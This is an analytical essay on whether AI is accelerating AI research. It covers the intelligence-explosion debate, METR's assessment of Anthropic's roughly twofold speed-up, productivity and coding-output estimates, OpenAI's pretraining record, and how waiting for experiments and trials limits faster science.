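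Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the difference between an average person and a genius is small compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, which allowed people to reach the moon. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast but who still had to wait for computers. He guessed that their progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still be an enormous change.

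These replies are strong arguments against the idea that greater intelligence makes little difference. Yudkowsky was less convincing when he said that a graph of the world economy disproves Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice. The economy grew partly because there were more people and machines, and Philippon found that productivity rises in roughly equal steps, which is close to what Chollet said about science. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single machine to have the same trouble. However, a company running a million AI researchers may well need a bureaucracy.

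Some of Chollet's claims are out of date. In 2017 he described AI systems as "hyper specialized" in narrow tasks such as playing Go and sorting images, whereas single models now write software, do mathematics and suggest experiments. AI has also begun to improve AI. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. But AI systems do this work in companies with thousands of employees and vast numbers of chips, which fits Chollet's view that intelligence depends on its surroundings. It is still unclear whether those surroundings will keep growth slow.

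### Thorstad's demand for evidence

Thorstad rejects the claim that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, which is a stronger claim than most in the current debate. He thinks it needs extraordinary evidence because growth could slow in so many ways. The pharmaceutical industry, for example, went from more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Employing AI researchers wouldn't change the fact that the easy discoveries have already been made. He also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and that chip makers are approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

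Self-improvement could still accelerate despite these constraints. AI labour may grow fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. A bottleneck can slow progress without stopping it, and Forethought argues that developers need only one way to improve AI that doesn't rely heavily on chips. People who expect an intelligence explosion don't usually deny that there are limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* says that progress will eventually reach them, so the disagreement is about how far away they are.

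Thorstad's other main argument is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction has improved only linearly. For chess and Go, the linear trend depends on measuring performance with Elo ratings instead of playing strength, which has grown exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon has since provided one, despite the weakness Ord found in it.

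The limits on transistors haven't stopped the growth of computing power for AI either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of it grows about 3.3-fold a year, largely because companies keep buying more chips. But this growth is very expensive, and it doesn't show that AI could keep improving without more computing power.

Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for sustained growth has held up better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supported a model of explosive growth by supposing that computers had kept doubling in power with roughly constant research effort, but the effort behind Moore's law had risen 18-fold. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person let him produce a computer when the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from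 the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Measurements of how much AI has sped up research since 2025 have the same weakness, because even a large and real speed-up could come from improvements that were unusually easy to find.

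## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. This is the best published estimate, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence for it before publication. Other measurements come from the companies' own records, trials with programmers and tests of research skill. Most of these also suggest a speed-up, but their estimates of its size differ.

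### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

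The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the pace to be "around twice" what it was, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

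When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or an answer key can show whether the model succeeded. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That may be true, but METR considers the connection between these scores and wider abilities uncertain. The tests are also becoming too easy, which makes the newest models harder to tell apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with METR's evaluations of public models.

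### A late arrival or a bigger model?

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page for short posts on LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that acceleration, because they weren't good enough yet. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's progress has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

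This explanation would also help account for the lower figure of 1.4, since the other companies' models include some that had already sped up. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is also consistent with the new pace having lasted for a year, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too.

Alternatively, one unusually large model may have distorted the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored so well because it belonged to a new tier of models larger than the company's Opus models. If so, progress might slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

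METR's data include unreleased models, which make a single jump much less likely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. So a larger model could explain part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

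### The missing evidence

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic without AI would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the reasons.

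METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material. The conclusions did depend on it, since Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

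Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One METR employee on the project declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. On the other hand, METR's researchers don't seem to have found what they were hoping to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

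Anthropic's own estimates were a little lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in an unpublished version was slightly under 2. Anthropic suspected that this was too high, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version.

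The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold. The company has promised to treat AI progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

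### Forty-five times the code

The companies' own figures are often much larger than 2. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a securities filing that October, the company put the share for September above 90%. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, just as a novelist who dictates a whole book to a computer types none of it but may finish only slightly sooner.

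The amount of code is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, the figure was more than 45 times as much. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

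Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated how much faster researchers work if they produce 8 times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only the coding, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, then research output per person rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This result hardly changes if the elasticity does. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people with a fast coding assistant spend less time coding, so an eightfold increase in code means that coding became more than 20 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and the same increase requires less than a fivefold speed-up in coding. The two effects almost cancel, but only when the amount of code increases by a factor of roughly 7 or 8. In the table below, the last two columns apply Kwa's formulas to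 the later figure of 45.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed, with 8 times the code | Research per person | Coding speed, with 45 times the code | Research per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.75 times | 550 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.83 times | 45 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.91 times | 23 times | 12 times |

With 45 times the code, the answer depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Anthropic could narrow down the answer by publishing what share of their time its researchers spend coding, which would be about 4% in the first row and about 96% in the last.

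The calculation also assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. AI often takes more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, eight times the code does only 4.4 times as much, and Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher drops to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program for visualising how the tasks in a project depend on one another. Some people may also code more because it has become more fun.

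Research as a whole speeds up less than individual researchers do, because experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55, if computing power stays the same. If each researcher works 2.83 times as fast, research as a whole is then 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed of research, each researcher would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

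### Feeling faster

Asking people how much AI speeds them up doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Still, if people can be wrong about whether AI helps at all, we shouldn't put much trust in their estimates of how much it helps.

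METR repeated the study with newer models, and the results suggest that AI now makes developers materially faster. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the method had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. If a developer has one task that AI would make ten times as fast and another that it would make 10% faster, and submits only the second, the measured speed-up is 10%. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer shows how much work they put into it. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested, but it couldn't say how large.

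Self-reports can overstate the gain, while a trial that loses the tasks best suited to AI understates it. A company could avoid the second problem by randomly assigning AI tools to whole teams for a few months and letting every team keep all of its work, though the teams without AI would probably object.

METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in February to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

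The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview comes from a March poll of 130 research employees, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the number would mean Anthropic would do equally well by keeping its AI or by giving it up and having every technical employee work four times as fast, including when thinking and sitting in meetings. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely.

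Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic, in its April description of Mythos Preview, said AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor "well short of" 2. If each researcher's gain had really been fourfold, the speed-up would have been about 2.1 by Greenblatt's formula. Either the staff overestimated their gains or labour matters less to progress than the formula implies.

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's data and expects Claude to lead its internal research by mid-2027. The share of research that Claude leads doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and made no difference to the rest, research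 would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, but the tasks it leads may be easier than those people keep for themselves.

### Tests of research skill

Tests can measure AI's ability directly, without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic has published three that cover different parts of research:

| Task | Result | What people decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
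| Make the code for training a small model run faster | Claude Opus 4 made it 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview 52 times in April 2026 | The goal and the checks for correct results |
| Find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one | AI agents closed 97% of the gap in performance, and two researchers closed 23% | The problem and the scoring |
| Choose the next step in a real investigation | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Which moments to test |

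The first task suits AI best because a computer can time every attempt. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, so Claude is far better than people at this kind of work. But if the code took up half of a project's time, running it 52 times as fast would make the whole project just under twice as fast.

In the second task, the agents proposed and tested their own ideas and shared the results with each other. They used about 800 hours and $18,000 of computing power, while the two researchers had about a week, so the comparison isn't equal. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. An improvement that works only in the experiment doesn't make the next model better, and good researchers try to spot such results early.

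The third task comes closest to testing judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation turned out, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. Using only moments when people made mistakes favours the AI, but it doesn't explain why newer models did better than older ones. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence than either number alone. The result would be more convincing if the judges had been people who didn't know where each suggestion came from.

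None of these tests requires an AI to decide which problem is worth working on. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, both in engineering and in research. METR similarly found in its interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

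### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is evidence from a second company. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and measures how well each predicts a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that the record would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety standards justified publishing it.

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. The loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so a late start on reasoning models can't explain the change at OpenAI the way it might at Anthropic.

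But the record doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. gw attributes the jump to a delayed round of training, citing a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research. OpenAI may also have had enough spare computing power by then to train several larger models in quick succession. In that case, people could have done most of the research at an ordinary pace. gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

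It is also unclear why the trend in broader measures of ability hasn't bent as sharply as the trend in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December note in which METR suggests that models differ in how well they use longer answers. A model that is better at predicting text might gain less from extra reasoning than others, so its overall ability would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

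Pachocki expects AI could help produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, according to Lorica. For now, OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

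Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, partly because METR's estimate is uncertain.

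Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so progressing 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need even more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly 10 times as productive, as if they had ten days to work for each day that passed. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times.

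Each of these steps is reasonable, but the later ones magnify any error in the first. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast and algorithms used to contribute half of it, algorithms have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the square of that is 3.2. METR's other estimates give results from 1.4 to 23. The agreement with the employees' reports is encouraging, but those reports have the same weaknesses as the fourfold estimate in the March poll.

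Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the researchers more and more. The naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how compounding can produce such an early date, and how much the result depends on the amount of progress each doubling of the pace requires. If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, the first doubling from today's doubled pace takes a year, the next six months and the next three. The pace goes to infinity two years from now. If each doubling requires only one year's worth of progress, that happens in one year. But if the first doubling requires two years' worth and each later one requires twice as much as the last, the pace doubles once a year and never goes to infinity.

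One doubling isn't enough evidence to determine which of these patterns is right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes compounding more plausible, but a bottleneck may become visible only after progress reaches it, and Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis. The calculation also assumes that a higher index score means an equal gain in every skill research requires. If AI kept getting better at running experiments but improved slowly at choosing them, people's decisions would limit the pace long before superintelligence.

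### Naam's weak loop

Naam published a sceptical case less than six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to make acceleration self-sustaining. If that threshold is 1, the feedback's strength is 0.1 to 0.2 by his calculation, compared with the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated.

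Naam argues that progress keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra agrees that progress gets harder, but concludes that because of this, a company that keeps up twice the old pace must be getting an enormous amount of help. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the pace has doubled. Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against that, at least for Anthropic.

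METR's figures also allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. When outside inputs keep growing at their usual rate, a loop of strength s eventually makes progress 1/(1−s) times as fast, so Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 gives a speed-up of only 1.11 to 1.25 times. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds it up about 1.7 times, which implies a strength of 0.42. The same calculation with the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives about 0.24.

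These numbers suggest that the loop is stronger than Naam thought but still below the threshold. They are rough, because the formula describes what happens after the effects have had time to build up. If much of the effect of 2026's models is still to come, the loop is stronger than the calculation implies. It could also be weaker, because a sudden improvement in AI tools speeds up research at first, but part of that gain fades as ideas get harder to find. Naam said that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so. He also called for better data, and METR's assessment soon provided some.

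### What a doubling can't show

A doubling of research speed is good evidence that AI helps, but it isn't by itself evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If Anthropic's engineers had received a very good but fixed set of research tools in October 2025, METR might still have measured a factor of about 2 a year later. The pace would then gradually fall back unless the company kept adding people and chips. A feedback loop with only half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration could also keep progress at twice the old pace as long as the company's inputs kept growing at their usual rate.

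Anthropic's inputs have kept growing. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but ordinary growth is already fast. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would raise the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year even if AI gave researchers no help. No leading company has held its staff and chips constant to see whether its models' progress would still accelerate, and none is likely to while its rivals are expanding.

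Scores over the next year could still provide a partial test. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. If AI gave Anthropic a one-time boost and the new pace holds, its best model should gain about 29 more points by October 2027. If the pace doubles smoothly over that year, the gain should be closer to 42. The difference would be easy to see on a good benchmark, but METR needs harder tasks than it has now to measure it.

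## From better AI to faster science

An AI system can get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at chemistry or medicine. Only the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms have to grow for the loop in AI research to speed up. If a company's AI halved the cost of training every month, its algorithms would improve explosively, even if a hospital laboratory found the same AI no more useful than last year's.

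In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress in broad capabilities also accelerates only if enough of each algorithmic gain carries over to them. Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, it starts growing 20% faster, but a given percentage gain in efficiency adds 30% less to broad capabilities than before. Broad capabilities then grow 16% more slowly after each doubling (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), while algorithmic progress keeps accelerating.

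This could happen if computers, which already do well at well-defined optimisation problems, needed only more computing power to surpass people at them, but practical work also required data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification. They find it plausible that a narrow acceleration would cover work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and that progress there would eventually spread to other work. If so, mathematics should speed up before medicine does.

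### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten. It starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling every 18 years. The number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, doubling every eleven weeks, because the supply of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold and each system needs a tenth as much computing power as it did the year before.

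They describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Annual percentages exaggerate the gap when growth compounds within the year; AI effort doubles about 80 times as fast. Their argument works with either number. If AI's contribution comes to equal that of the world's ten million or so researchers, which they think likely within two decades, it will make up nearly all of the total a year later.

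Ten times the research effort wouldn't bring ten times the progress, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require effort to grow 600-fold over those ten years. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, but effort still grows ten-million-fold. By their model, that is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

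In Jones's equation, the figure of 600 depends on how much work researchers duplicate. If human effort has grown by 4% a year and progress has been steady, the required increase is about 900-fold with no duplication (λ = 1). With more duplication, it rises to 8,500-fold at λ = 0.6 and three-million-fold at λ = 0.3. The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, cancels out. All three increases are below ten million, so the argument holds even if much of the work is duplicated.

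The argument is more vulnerable in treating research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the delays caused by experiments, equipment and physical labour by raising the required increase tenfold, but that factor is a guess. If thinking and experiments are complements, with an elasticity of substitution well below 1, even a billion times as much thinking might not be enough.

To show what such a decade would be like, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project drops its first bomb three months after it begins. People don't speed up, so it is as if the century had taken its usual time but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

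The replay also shows where faster thinking would not have helped. The list of the century's achievements includes high-yield crops. The agronomist Norman Borlaug bred his wheat in Mexico by planting at two sites with different seasons, which gave him two generations a year instead of one. To do the same work ten times faster, he would have needed twenty generations a year.

### The ceiling set by waiting

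If a project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for cells, patients or instruments, infinitely fast thinking makes it ten times as fast. More generally, if waiting takes up a share w of the time and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(w + (1−w)/s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
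| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. Unless waiting times get shorter, a project can speed up that much only if it now spends no more than a tenth of its time waiting. A typical biology lab project probably spends more than that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so it doesn't have to move at the pace of the slowest one. If half of all research didn't speed up and the other half went 19 times as fast, the average speedup would still be tenfold. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on progress in one field making up for the lack of it in another. If mathematics and computer science advanced by a hundred years while medicine advanced by ten, most of that progress would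 not help a patient with kidney disease.

Their other reply is that AI would change how scientists run experiments. If experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people or robots to run many more at once. Each of these changes would mean fewer waits for results or more learned from each wait. If a project needed half as many rounds of experiments, the ceiling on its speed would double. However, nobody can tell how many rounds are unnecessary without knowing what the experiments would have found.

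The ceiling limits how fast one project can finish, not how many projects can run at once. If a thousand laboratories each run a two-year experiment, they produce a thousand results after two years. More thinking can therefore increase the rate of discovery even when it can't make the first discovery come sooner. Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the one before, as in breeding wheat.

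### Amodei's forecast for biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argued that a small number of discoveries, many of them new tools, account for much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made some of them decades earlier. For example, researchers first noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. A cleverer researcher might have seen the possibility sooner, but part of the delay came from the experiments scientists did to find out what CRISPR does.

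Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions can't be answered without new data, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People slow things down through laws, habits and reluctance to change. The fifth limit is the laws of physics. He expected AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, though not around physics.

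Drugs are the hardest test of his forecast, because they have to wait for people. According to a 2021 study by the trade group BIO and its partners, a drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first trial in people to approval:

| Stage | Average time | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Small groups take rising doses, and doctors watch each group before raising the dose |
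| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Up to a few hundred patients take the drug to see whether it works and at what dose |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or a comparison treatment |
| Review | 1.3 years | Regulators examine the results |

At this pace, a drug that AI invented on the first day of Amodei's decade would reach the market six months after the decade ended. If discovery and laboratory work used to take another five years, doing all of it instantly would shorten the process from 15.5 years to 10.5, making it only about one and a half times as fast. So his forecast requires faster trials as well as faster discovery.

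### Which waits can get shorter

Trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with three times the benefit needs a ninth as many patients. A trial that recruits 900 patients at 30 a month and follows each of them for two years takes 54 months. If the drug had three times the benefit, the trial would need only 100 patients and take about 27 months, 24 of them for follow-up.

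Smaller trials, however, can miss rare side effects. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand, however well the drug works. Regulators could approve the drug after a small trial and keep monitoring the people who take it, but they would then learn of a side effect the trial missed only after it had harmed some of those people.

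Better candidates would also fail less often. In the BIO study, only about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 won approval. Phase 2 had the lowest pass rate, under 30%. If AI doubled that rate, approvals would double, but no drug would be approved any sooner.

Running trials in parallel would help patients sooner. If each of ten drugs for a disease has an independent 8% chance of success, a company that tests them all at once has a 57% chance that at least one succeeds in about ten years. Testing them one after another could take a century. But ten drugs based on the same mistaken theory are likely to fail together, and trials compete for patients, especially when a disease is rare. Researchers who run trials in parallel also can't use the results of one trial to design the drug for the next.

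Simulation works best for processes that scientists already understand well. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention pharmacokinetics, which describes how the body absorbs and gets rid of a drug. A good simulation could replace some early tests and help researchers choose doses. To predict whether an unfamiliar drug slows dementia, a simulation would need to represent how the disease works, and scientists would have to learn much of that from patients.

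Amodei pointed to the COVID vaccines as evidence that trials can be fast. Regulators authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The companies overlapped the trial phases and recruited tens of thousands of volunteers, and the virus was spreading so quickly that enough of them caught it within months to show whether the vaccine worked. Few diseases allow this. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent strokes over ten years can measure a faster substitute, such as blood pressure, if they have checked that it predicts strokes, but they still need ten years to observe the effects of ten years of use.

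### Proofs need no patients

Little besides a lack of ideas slows mathematicians down, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Abundant thinking should therefore have its largest effect in mathematics, which changed faster than any other field in 2026.

Results from the year before were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have achieved any one of these results in a few months.

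On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models finished a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, and a version in Lean was ready the next day. Waves can focus very sharply, as light does at the bottom of a swimming pool. Roughly, the conjecture is that such extreme focus can't last, so waves are much more spread out at a typical moment than when they are most focused. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the models had proved it in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture about the space a needle needs to point in every direction. People had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

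On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous question in computer science. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent adds up certain products of entries, and the determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. A computer can exploit the resulting cancellations to find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the table's size. The proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

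Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about e^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant, and OpenAI's gives a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power n^k equals e^(k·log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every power of n. They are still far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes.

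The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it but had improved a bound on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

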